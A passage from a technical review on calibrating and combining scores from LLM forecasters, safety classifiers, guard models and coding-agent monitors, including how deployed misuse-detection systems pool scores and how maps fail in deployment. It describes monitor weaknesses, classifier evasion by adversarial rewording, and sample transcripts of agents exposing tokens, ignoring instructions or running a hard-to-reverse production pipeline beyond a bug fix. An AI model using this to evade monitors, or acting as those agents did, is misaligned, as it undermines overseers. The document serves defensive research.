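The Platt maps also transferred poorly. On 3,208 questions from a third platform, Kalshi, the map for Qwen3-32B raised the ECE from 0.097 to 0.148, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator lowered it to 0.059.

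### Pairs of weaker models

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, each with at least 1,000 ForecastBench questions that every model in the group had answered. In each group they identified the model with the best Brier score and paired up the rest, forming 1,121 pairs in total. They fitted each pair's weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

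In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the strongest model. As a control, Platt scaling was applied to each weaker model separately. The best of these matched the strongest model in seven groups but the best pair in only two.

This is evidence that combining models adds something that recalibrating one model can't, but the comparison favours the pairs. In a group of 16 models, the 15 weaker ones form 105 pairs. Peng and colleagues picked the best weaker model and the best pair on the test questions, so the pairs had more chances to do well by luck. They also didn't recalibrate the strongest model. Across all the pairs, 28% matched the strongest model, compared with 6% when using a plain average.

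The pairs did get a form of recalibration, because their weights didn't have to add up to one. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with 0.23, so two forecasts of 0.7 combine to 0.48. This mainly corrects a tendency to predict "yes" too often. The best pair's weights added up to between 0.66 and 0.80 in nine groups, including all five where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains. In the other seven, which all include newer models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the sum was between 0.99 and 1.06.

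Peng and colleagues also fitted weights to the models' log odds. The sum of these weights acts like the slope in temperature scaling. Among the best pairs, the sum was above 1 in 10 of 12 groups of politics questions but below 1 in 7 of 9 groups of finance questions. Combining two forecasts of 0.7 gave about 0.73 in one politics group and 0.56 in a finance group with nearly the same models. Using a single slope for both subjects would have made the forecasts for one of them worse.

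### When averaging five runs is enough

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found little need for recalibration. Murphy's agent searches the web in steps, updating a written summary of the evidence and a probability after each one. Murphy tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions and averaged five runs for each.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Platt scaling produced no clear overall gain, even with a separate offset for each source of questions. Preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, showed small gains. These were about twice as large when the prompt didn't include the human crowd's forecast, which is well calibrated and so leaves less to correct.

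Murphy also tried pulling the averaged log odds toward zero when the runs disagreed, but no adjustment performed best in cross-validation. The method could only move forecasts toward 0.5, so the result doesn't show whether extremizing would have helped.

### Repeated runs and different models

Repeated runs of one model have the same expected accuracy, so any disagreement between them makes their average better than a typical run. When two models have unequal Brier scores, their average beats the better one only if the disagreement term D exceeds half the difference between the scores. For scores of 0.15 and 0.17, D has to be above 0.01. Plain averaging beat both members in 66% of Peng and colleagues' pairs, so D was usually large enough, though they don't report it directly.

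Alur and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of D for two very different sources, their forecasting system and a prediction market. On 1,610 questions from the market, the system had a Brier score of 0.126, the market price had 0.111, and a combination with about one-third of the weight on the system had 0.106. These scores imply a D of about 0.01, roughly twice the figure for ten runs of o3, though the questions were different. The theorem therefore matters more for such a combination, if its sources are calibrated.

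The average forecast can improve even as D falls, so a large D isn't a goal in itself. On Murphy's market questions, adding the written summary to Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the typical standard deviation between runs from 0.094 to 0.030. If the spread was similar on every question, D fell from about 0.009 to 0.001. The Brier score of the five-run average improved from about 0.045 to 0.025. Much of the earlier disagreement was evidently noise that the better individual forecasts didn't have.

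Runs can also disagree because their searches take different paths and find different evidence. Murphy's agent estimated the probability that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" by July 2025. One run gave 0.28 after working out that the site used static maps, which take years to update. The average of all five runs was 0.57, and the site didn't make the change. Extremizing with a slope of √3 would have made the forecast worse by raising it to 0.62.

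### What carries over to judges and classifiers

A team can use the same method to fit slopes to single judges or classifiers and to their average, but it shouldn't reuse a slope fitted to forecasters. o3's forecasts were underconfident, Claude Sonnet 4's were overconfident, and the best correction differed between politics and finance. For rare harms, the correction also has to move probabilities toward or away from the base rate instead of one half.

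The labels are harder to replace. An event settles a forecaster's question, whereas the label used to score a judge is often a person's opinion. Alur and colleagues faced a similar problem when they forecast live markets in August 2025. Only 64 markets had closed by the time they scored the forecasts, so they compared another 1,750 forecasts with the market price. A map fitted to those prices would reproduce the traders' mistakes, just as one fitted to Arena votes preserves the voters' preferences. Similarly, a map fitted to a stronger model's verdicts would reproduce that model's mistakes.

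Delayed outcomes also affect forecasting and misuse detection differently. Most forecasting questions have a deadline, so a researcher can wait until all the outcomes are known before fitting the map. Misuse may come to light months later or never, and until then it looks like a harmless request. A map fitted to such records would make the probability of misuse too low, and collecting more of them wouldn't correct it.

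## Safety classifiers and agent monitors

Classifiers that detect misuse can need larger corrections than the forecasters in the last section, even before averaging. Safety-Flag, Hu's content moderation benchmark, is especially useful here because every model scored the same items. Hu took about 200 items, half harmful and half benign, from each of seven existing benchmarks. The items include adversarial prompts, toxic dialogue, immoral actions and harmless questions that look dangerous. Six general-purpose language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters classified each item as flagged or not flagged, and Hu used their token probabilities as scores.

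### Opposite biases

All six models were overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, averaging over 20 random splits.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | Best temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 9% | 5.9 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 6.2 | 16.9% | 3.7% |
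| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 8.1 | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 5.7 | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 2.7 | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 9.0 | 36.8% | 11.8% |

Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 for OLMo and 6.0 for Mistral, with the other models in between. It changes the scores drastically; for example, Llama's temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62.

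Even so, Llama ended up with more than twice the calibration error of any other model. Temperature scaling never moves a score across 0.5, so it doesn't change any verdicts. Llama flags nearly everything, and on these balanced items only 52% of its flags are correct. OLMo has the opposite bias and misses more than half of the harmful items.

Averaging Llama and OLMo would cancel their biases only if the biases were equally strong. Suppose a team counts each flag as 1 and each non-flag as 0, then averages the two models' scores. The table uses Hu's error rates and assumes the models are conditionally independent, which real models probably aren't.

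| Flagged by | Share of items | Average verdict | Share harmful | Average after calibrating each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25% | 1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Llama only | 63% | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| OLMo only | 3% | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Neither | 9% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The models disagree on 66% of items. The average probability for each of those items is 0.5, but only 41% of them are harmful. Platt scaling can correct this with its intercept, but temperature scaling adjusts only the slope, which always leaves 0.5 unchanged.

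A single intercept for the average still treats items that only OLMo flags the same as items that only Llama flags, although the former are much more likely to be harmful. Calibrating each model with its own intercept before averaging separates the two cases. A flag from OLMo then becomes a probability of 0.82 and a flag from Llama 0.52, and the averages in the last column rank the four groups correctly. All four averages are too close to the base rate of 0.5, as the theorem predicts when the individual models are calibrated, so they need a second map with a slope above 1.

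The intercept can also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo's bias on the ethics benchmark reversed. Before the swap, it missed 80% of harmful items and flagged 3% of benign ones. Afterward, it missed 2% of harmful items and flagged 73% of benign ones. An intercept fitted to the first prompt would have made the second prompt's scores worse.

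### Guard models

Dedicated guard models did better in Hu's comparison but were also biased. Hu tested four of them on the same items, leaving out the ethics benchmark. They flagged between 4% and 19% of benign items, against an average of 33% for the general-purpose models. However, Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50%. A pool of these two would be biased towards "safe" and need an intercept that raises its harm scores.

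An earlier audit by Liu and colleagues covered nine guards and 12 datasets. The guards' average ECE ranged from 14% to 29% on prompts and from 11% to 28% on responses. In the plotted examples, most predictions by Llama Guard and WildGuard had confidence above 90%.

Temperature scaling helped much less in this audit. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on a single dataset and applied it to all the others, because many datasets had no separate data for fitting. No guard's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 percentage points, and one guard's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Hu's test was easier because the fitting and test items came from the same benchmarks, though the two studies also used different models.

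Liu and colleagues also tried two ways of estimating an intercept without labels. Contextual calibration gives the guard a blank input and treats its output as bias. Llama Guard 2 rates a blank prompt 98.9% safe, and dividing out that bias turns a 10% probability of "unsafe" into 91%. Contextual calibration reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of six guards, but raised it on responses for seven of nine. Batch calibration instead uses the guard's average score on a batch of unlabelled requests, which in effect assumes that harmful and benign requests are equally common. It raised every guard's average ECE on prompts.

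ECE can miss the errors that most damage a pool. *Safety Reconstructed* compared 13 guards on seven benchmarks not used to train its own guard. The table gives averages for six of them.

| Guard | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
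| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.1% | 0.166 | 0.51 |

Llama Guard 4 has a better ECE and Brier score than ShieldGemma but more than three times its log loss. Llama Guard 4's log loss is well above the 0.69 that always predicting 50% would give. It must sometimes assign almost no probability to the correct label.

The paper also counted wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard made these errors considerably more often than LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text instead of predicting a single verdict token.

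Logarithmic pooling gives extra weight to confident forecasts, which is dangerous when the most confident guard is wrong. This is a reason to prefer the linear pool. Suppose one guard gives the correct label a probability of one in a million and another gives it 0.5. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.25, with a log loss of 1.4. Averaging the log odds gives 0.001, with a log loss of 6.9.

### Guards whose scores are all zero or one

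Some guards produce almost no scores between zero and one. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning, typically in about 240 tokens, before giving a verdict. The reasoning has effectively settled the answer by then, and 99.8% of the verdict probabilities were at zero or one.

Averaging such guards amounts to counting votes, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. If each of three guards falsely flags 10% of benign requests and their errors are independent, requiring one vote gives a false-alarm rate of 27%, two votes 2.8% and three votes 0.1%. A team that can tolerate 1% has to require all three votes, and so misses more misuse than it would with a threshold that gave exactly 1%. Na found that keeping false alarms to 1% for a single guard of this kind preserved only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful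 cases it catches.

A recalibration map can assign a better probability to each vote count, but it can't separate requests with the same count. If the software still has the original logits, they may distinguish requests whose probabilities all round to 1.

Running the same reasoning guard several times wouldn't help much either. Na sampled the guard's reasoning five times per case, and two runs disagreed on only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. For votes of 0 or 1, 2D can't exceed this disagreement rate, however many runs there are. A single vote's deviation, the measure of overconfidence used earlier, equals its error rate. If that were 17%, averaging runs on text could lower the deviation only to about 14.5%, so the vote share would still be badly overconfident.

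Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, computes a probability directly, without reasoning first. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. It was slightly more accurate than the reasoning guard on response moderation, so a team that plans to pool scores may lose no accuracy there by choosing guards that don't reason first. The reasoning guard was better on prompts, mainly those with images.

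### Averaging over paraphrases and continuations

A team can also average one guard's scores over several wordings of the same text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, found that rewording a text without changing its meaning can alter a guard's score considerably. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41.

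Six guards were trained to give every paraphrase of a response the same score. Using the mean of the paraphrases' scores as the target made the guards more consistent but pushed their scores towards "safe". On average, accuracy fell by a relative 0.7% for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. A target that shifted away from a few unusually high or low scores raised accuracy by a relative 2.8% and 2.4% (about 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points), and the full method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 40%. Agreement between paraphrases therefore doesn't guarantee that the shared score is right, since a guard that labels every response safe is also perfectly consistent.

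*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) averages verdicts for a different purpose, to create training targets for a guard. The guard estimates, from the first few tokens of a response, the probability that the finished response will be unsafe. For each target, *ProbGuard* samples 16 continuations from the same starting point and averages a judge model's verdicts on them. If the judge finds four of the 16 unsafe, the target is 0.25.

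This average of judgments doesn't need extremizing. Each verdict concerns a different continuation, so the average estimates how often continuations turn out unsafe, whereas the theorem applies when several members estimate the probability of the same event. The average still has sampling error, with a standard error of up to 0.125 for 16 continuations, plus any bias in the judge.

On one dataset, the resulting guard had an ECE of 2.5%, compared with 9.8% for the best alternative. But Huang and colleagues measured ECE against the judge's averaged verdicts, the same kind of target they had trained the guard to predict. If the judge is too lenient, a guard that matches it perfectly will underestimate the risk.

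### Severity grades from agent monitors

Monitors for AI agents often grade how serious a problem is instead of estimating whether one exists. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models as monitors on 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions. An AI system had inserted problems such as exposed passwords, unauthorized deletions or ignored instructions into real sessions. Each monitor graded severity from 1 to 10.

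Claude models tended to grade leniently, and some other monitors, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded harshly. In one transcript, an agent committed a website token to a configuration file and correctly noted that such tokens are public by design. The reference grade was 2. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the transcript a 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it a 1, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7.

Averaging models from different developers worked better than averaging repeated runs of one model. Averaging repeated runs removes random variation but keeps the model's bias, and the strongest models vary little between runs anyway. Averaging two cheap models often beats one run of an expensive model.

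| Monitors | Rank correlation with reference | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model for each measure | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Best three for each measure | 0.92 | 0.82 |

These modest gains are probably overstated because Apollo Research selected the best combinations on the same transcripts it used to evaluate them. The improvement in absolute error is also hard to interpret because Apollo Research doesn't report recalibrating single monitors before comparing them with the averages. If a monitor always grades one point too low, for example, adding one point fixes the bias without a second monitor. The rank correlation is better evidence that a second model adds information, since no increasing function applied to a single monitor's scores could improve it.

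Models from the same developer often made similar errors. Apollo Research subtracted each monitor's grade from the reference grade and correlated these differences across transcripts. The correlation reached 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Gemini models showed no comparable pattern. By the formula for effective votes, two monitors with a correlation of 0.78 count as 1.12 independent ones, and adding more equally correlated monitors cannot raise the total above 1.28.

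Some of this correlation may come from the reference grades. If a reference grade is two points too high, every monitor appears to grade that transcript two points too low. A pipeline of several models produced the reference grades, using knowledge of which problem had been inserted. Apollo Research adjusted the pipeline until it matched its staff's judgment in 99 of 100 transcripts checked by hand. The pipeline could still share biases with the monitors, so a high score shows agreement with other models but not necessarily accuracy. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any monitor had with the reference.

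The mix of severities in the transcripts also reflects what Apollo Research chose to insert, and only 45 transcripts have a reference grade of 10. Each monitor was also told which type of problem to look for. A map fitted to these grades might not suit ordinary sessions, most of which presumably contain no serious problem.

### Does averaging compress the grades?

The theorem also covers grades. If each monitor is calibrated, so that the transcripts it grades 7, for example, have an average severity of 7, the theorem implies that the averaged grades will be too close to the overall mean. High averages would then need raising and low ones lowering.

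Apollo Research published calibration curves for its best combinations, but the curves can't show this effect. They plot monitors' grades against reference severity, so the curve for a monitor that grades too leniently falls below the diagonal. The theorem is about the reverse, the average severity of transcripts that receive a given grade.

Among transcripts with a reference grade of 8, the combination's mean grade is the average of the members' mean grades. If the members average 6 and 7 on those transcripts, their combination averages 6.5, however much they disagree on individual transcripts. The disagreement term D therefore has no effect on the curve. Even a calibrated monitor's curve would usually fall below the diagonal at high severities, because some serious problems look minor in the transcript.

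One could test the prediction by grouping transcripts by their averaged grade and comparing each group's mean reference severity with that grade. Judging by the published errors, the effect would probably be small for the best pair. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each had a mean absolute error of about 0.9, and their average had 0.85. If the errors are roughly normal, averaging lowers the mean squared error from 1.27 to 1.13, so D is about 0.14. If the averaged grades have a standard deviation of 2, the slope formula gives 1.03. An averaged grade three points above the mean should then rise by 0.1, far less than the typical error of 0.85.

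A team with a panel like this should worry more about individual biases. In another transcript, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production pipeline, which changed data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference grade was 8, but Opus 4.8 gave it 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. Their average of 6 is two points too low because all three were lenient, and correcting for D would barely change that average.

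### How deployed systems combine scores

Two AI developers described systems for detecting misuse in January 2026, and neither treats a combined score as a probability.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the chatbot's internal activations scores every exchange at almost no cost. If its score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines their log odds:

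final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

The weights add up to one, so this is logarithmic pooling. The system refuses if the final score is above a threshold. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

Cunningham and colleagues use "calibrating" to mean setting each classifier's threshold so that, in their experiments, it refuses 0.1% of a standard set of user conversations. This controls how often the classifier refuses, but not what share of the refusals are justified. Recalibrating the final score with an increasing map and resetting the threshold in the same way wouldn't change which conversations are refused, because the map keeps the scores in the same order.

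Their results do support combining different kinds of classifier. In an earlier experiment, they averaged the log odds of several pairs, choosing each pair's weights on the test set. A probe and a small external classifier together missed fewer harmful exchanges than either alone, and fewer than a pair of external classifiers that needed more compute. The probe's and small classifier's scores were also less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data.

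To read the final score as a probability, Anthropic would have to fit a calibration map on labelled exchanges that the first-stage probe had flagged. Only flagged exchanges get a final score, and a random sample of conversations would contain almost no flagged exchanges.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini. They also tested combining a probe with a language model. The system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold. Requests that score in between go to the language model, whose yes/no verdict replaces the probe's score rather than being averaged with it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding 8% of cases,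 the error rate was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions 2. If the security questions are ignored, the best threshold for a single probe is roughly the score that is ten times as common among attacks as among ordinary requests. The weights reflect both how rare attacks are and how serious each error is, so the team doesn't need to calculate the probability that a given request is an attack.

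OpenAI also runs classifiers in stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first uses little compute to check whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic, and a second, which uses more, examines the conversations that do.

A developer would need calibrated probabilities for other purposes, such as estimating how much misuse gets through or combining a score with an account's history. None of these descriptions covers such a use.

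### A test with existing data

No published study appears to have tested how recalibration affects a pool of safety classifiers. Hu evaluated models one at a time and left moderation by several models to future work. But Hu released each model's verdict and confidence on every item, so anyone could run the test without querying the models again.

The data include token probabilities from the six general-purpose models and four guards on the same items. A researcher could use five-fold cross-fitting throughout. The first step would be to average the raw scores and fit a slope and intercept to the average. The slope would probably be below 1 because the individual models are so overconfident, unless they disagree enough for averaging to offset that overconfidence.

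The second step would be to calibrate each model separately, average the results and fit another slope and intercept. The theorem predicts a slope above 1 this time. For k calibrated members with equally variable scores, the formula 1 + D / Var(p) simplifies to

slope = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two members' scores. Six models with a correlation of 0.6 would give a slope of 1.5, and a correlation of 0.9 would give 1.09. With about 1,400 items, the margin of error on the slope would be roughly 0.07, so the test could detect even the smaller effect. (This assumes that the pooled score has a variance of about 0.08 and that the items are independent.)

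The most useful comparison would be of log loss on held-out items for five methods: the raw average, the average of calibrated models, the raw average recalibrated with one map, calibration both before and after averaging, and stacking. If calibrating both before and after averaging did no better than calibrating only before, the miscalibration caused by pooling would be too small to matter in practice. Running the comparison separately for Llama and OLMo would test whether opposite biases need separate intercepts, as in the example above.

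The researcher would have to exclude some data. Two of the guards, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, which would inflate their scores there. The ethics benchmark doesn't fit the guards' purpose. Half of the items are harmful, so the fitted intercepts would be far too high for a service where misuse is rare.

The labels are another source of uncertainty, because each benchmark defines harm differently. Hu had two newer models relabel 150 items from six of the benchmarks, and their chance-corrected agreement with the original labels was 0.89 and 0.87. On the Aegis items it was only 0.68 and 0.61. Some of the members' shared errors on Aegis may be disputes about what counts as unsafe, which a recalibration map would treat as mistakes. Repeating the analysis without Aegis would show how much the fitted slope depends on those items.

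## When a fitted map fails in deployment

A team that applies a recalibration map to new cases assumes that they are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the two sets together wouldn't change their joint distribution. The map requires only the weaker condition that the share of positives at each score stays the same. Even this condition often fails in AI systems, and the right repair depends on what has changed.

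### Different base rates

Suppose harmful requests receive score s with frequency f₁(s) and harmless ones with frequency f₀(s). By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm at that score are f₁(s)/f₀(s) times the base-rate odds. If only the base rate changes, the ratio f₁(s)/f₀(s) is the same in both settings, so

deployment odds = map's odds × (deployment base-rate odds / calibration base-rate odds).

For example, a team might fit its map on data that are half harmful, like Safety-Flag, and use it on a service where 0.1% of requests are harmful. The base-rate odds fall from 1 to 1/999. An output of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 9/999 at the new base rate, or a probability of 0.9%.

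| Map's output | Probability of harm at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |
| 0.9999 | 91% |

On the log-odds scale, the correction subtracts 6.9 from every output, so it changes the intercept of a Platt map but not the slope. It also makes small errors near the top of the scale matter much more. A benchmark with 700 harmless items is too small to distinguish 0.999 from 0.9999, but on the service 0.999 corresponds to an even chance of harm and 0.9999 to a chance of about 91%.

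The team should apply the correction once, after the map has adjusted the pooled score. Suppose two members score a request 0.9 and 0.1, and the map leaves their average of 0.5 unchanged. Correcting that 0.5 gives 0.1%. Correcting the members' scores first gives 0.9% and 0.01%, which average 0.45%, and the team would need a new map for that average.

The formula assumes label shift, meaning that scores have the same distribution within each class in both settings. Benchmarks can easily violate this assumption. If a benchmark's harmless items include many questions that look dangerous, high scores will be more common among those items than among ordinary harmless requests. If high scores are ten times as common, an output of 0.9 should become 8% rather than the 0.9% the formula gives.

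The assumption doesn't always make sense. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) gives the example of weather, where today's atmospheric conditions lead to tomorrow's rain. There is no reason to expect the conditions that precede rain to stay the same when rain becomes more common. The assumption is more natural for misuse, because a user's intention comes before the request.

Knowing the true base rate can't supply information that the scores lack. *MASH-Bench* (2026) tested this with classifiers of mass-shooting risk that had failed on data from a new source. Even with the correct base rates, the classifiers identified none of the cases in the highest risk class.

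When the deployment base rate is unknown, a team can estimate it from unlabelled requests with an expectation-maximization (EM) procedure. The procedure starts with the old base rate, corrects every score, takes the average corrected score as the new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a list of options. They resampled five datasets to change the class frequencies. EM lowered the expected calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev had been worst calibrated, and had no clear effect on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled data helped far more. The changes in class frequency they tested were much smaller than a fall from 50%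 to 0.1%.

### Too few positives

Labelling the service's own traffic avoids the base-rate problem, but at a base rate of 0.1%, 10,000 random requests contain only about ten harmful ones, and could easily contain five or fifteen by chance. Labelling more of the uncertain and high-scoring requests yields many more positives, as in this invented example of a service with a million requests.

| Pooled score | Requests | Harmful | Random sample | Harmful in it | Targeted sample | Harmful in it | Weight |
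|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 198 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 400 | 90 | 4 | 4,000 | 178 | 2.25 |
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 |

Both samples use 10,000 labels, but the targeted one contains about 680 harmful requests instead of ten. Harmful requests are overrepresented in it, at 6.8%, so the team has to weight each case by one over its probability of selection. A low-scoring request had a 1 in 198 chance of being selected, so it counts as 198 requests. With these weights, the estimated total is again about 1,000 harmful requests in a million.

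If selection depends only on the pooled score, the share of positives at each score doesn't change, and a flexible map fitted without weights would still be right. The weights matter when selection uses anything else. In an earlier example, one classifier gave 0.9 and the other 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Of these requests, 85% were misuse when one particular classifier gave the 0.9, and 55% when the other did. If the team samples the 85% group three times as often, the unweighted share of misuse at 0.7 is 77.5%, and weighting restores the correct 70%.

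*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this kind of sampling to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Selecting items in proportion to both views and a risk score produced 6 to 11 times as many positives as selecting by views alone. In a simulation, this narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the score itself did, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then carried very large weights.

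Targeted sampling can still fail to find misuse that every member scores as safe. In the table, the 5,000 labeled low-scoring requests will often include no harmful ones. That result would still be compatible with a harmful rate of up to 0.06%, or about 600 of the 990,000 low-scoring requests, which is more harmful requests than the high-scoring group contains.

### Users who adapt

Users who want to evade a classifier change how they write, so harmful requests receive lower scores than they did in the calibration data. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) reports that a classifier that labeled prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of adversarially reworded ones.

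The base-rate correction can't repair this, because the scores within the harmful class have changed. Suppose half of the 500 harmful requests in the table's high-scoring group are reworded and now score low. The base rate is still 0.1%, but the harmful share falls from 50% to 33% in the high-scoring group and rises from 0.010% to 0.035% in the low-scoring group.

Because there are fewer high scores, EM would wrongly estimate that the base rate had fallen to about 0.05%. The corrected probability for the high group, 34%, would happen to be nearly right. For the low group, the correction would lower the probability to 0.005%, even though the true figure had more than tripled. A team that relies on unlabelled scores could therefore conclude that misuse is declining just as users are learning to avoid detection. To tell the two apart, the team would need fresh labels, including labels for low-scoring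 requests.

### A new or updated member

Replacing one member of a panel changes the disagreement term D, and so changes the correction the average needs. If two calibrated members have equally variable scores, a correlation of 0.5 and a base rate of one half, the slope formula gives a slope of 1.33 for their average, which turns 0.8 into 0.9. If the team then replaces one of them with another calibrated model whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the remaining member's, the slope should be 1.05, and 0.8 should become only 0.82. Both members are calibrated, so testing the new model on its own wouldn't reveal that the old map is now overconfident.

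Even a change in a model's settings can have a large effect. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) applied conformal prediction to eight small language models answering multiple-choice questions. The method gives a set of candidate answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. When calibration and deployment used the same settings, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the temperature or numerical precision differed, the average fell to 63.9%, even though the models and questions were the same. The effect varied widely, and for some combinations of model and dataset a mismatch did little harm or made the sets larger than necessary.

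This failure is easy to repair if the team has kept its labelled cases. The correct label for a request doesn't depend on which classifier scored it, so the team can run the new panel on the old cases and refit the map without new labels. It should refit the map after every change to a model, prompt or setting. The team can detect unannounced updates to a hosted model by regularly rescoring a fixed set of requests.

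The saved labels don't help in the same way when the panel judges another model's answers and that model changes, because the new answers have no labels and the judges may make different mistakes on them.

### Labels from a related model

Human labels are expensive, so teams often use a language model's verdicts instead, as Apollo Research did for its agent transcripts. If that model shares the panel's mistakes, the map will reflect how often the model agrees with the panel instead of how often requests are harmful. Suppose 700 of 1,000 requests with a pooled score of 0.9 are harmful, and the labelling model marks all of them as harmful, along with 200 of the 300 harmless ones. Because 900 requests are then labelled harmful, the map leaves the score at 0.9 when it should lower it to 0.7.

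Correcting for the labelling model's average error rate wouldn't fix this. The model might wrongly flag only 1% of harmless requests overall, but it flags two-thirds of the harmless ones in this group, because the requests that mislead the panel also mislead the model. Using the 1% figure changes the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.899. The team needs human labels at each level of the pooled score, particularly where the panel is confident.

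When a harm is rare, even independent labelling errors are serious. Dobi and colleagues point out that at a base rate of 0.1%, a labelling model that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items produces about as many false positives as true positives. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, has people review a random part of each sample, and rechecks the labelling model against expert labels whenever it changes.

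### Maps that keep updating

If the needed correction keeps changing, a team could adjust the map after every new label. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, do this for pooled forecasts of continuous quantities. When an outcome becomes known, they find its percentile in the pooled distribution and shift the map's parameters in the direction that would have improved that forecast's log score. Because they don't know how quickly the map should adjust, they run five versions, from one that stays fixed to one that adjusts quickly, and give more weight to those that have done well recently. An optional neural network adds a second map based on features of the current forecast's shape, such as its width, which are known before the outcome.

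The tests used monthly returns for nine currencies from 1990 to 2020 and quarterly US inflation from 1961 to 2014. The main currency pool was already close to calibrated, and no map significantly improved its log score. A second way of combining the currency forecasts gave distributions that were too wide, and the updating beta maps brought significant gains there for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen. The inflation pool was clearly miscalibrated, and every map corrected most of the problem. A static beta curve raised the inflation log score by 0.032, slightly more than the updating ones, which raised it by 0.026 and 0.029, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The updating maps did significantly improve the 90% and 95% prediction intervals for inflation.

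The simulations explain these mixed results. The updating filters without the network did worse than a static map in six of seven scenarios, because they kept reacting to noise or adapted too late. They did clearly better when the forecasters alternated between close agreement and wide disagreement, which required opposite corrections. After a switch to wide disagreement, the network improved the forecasts immediately, while the filters alone barely improved them for at least 30 periods.

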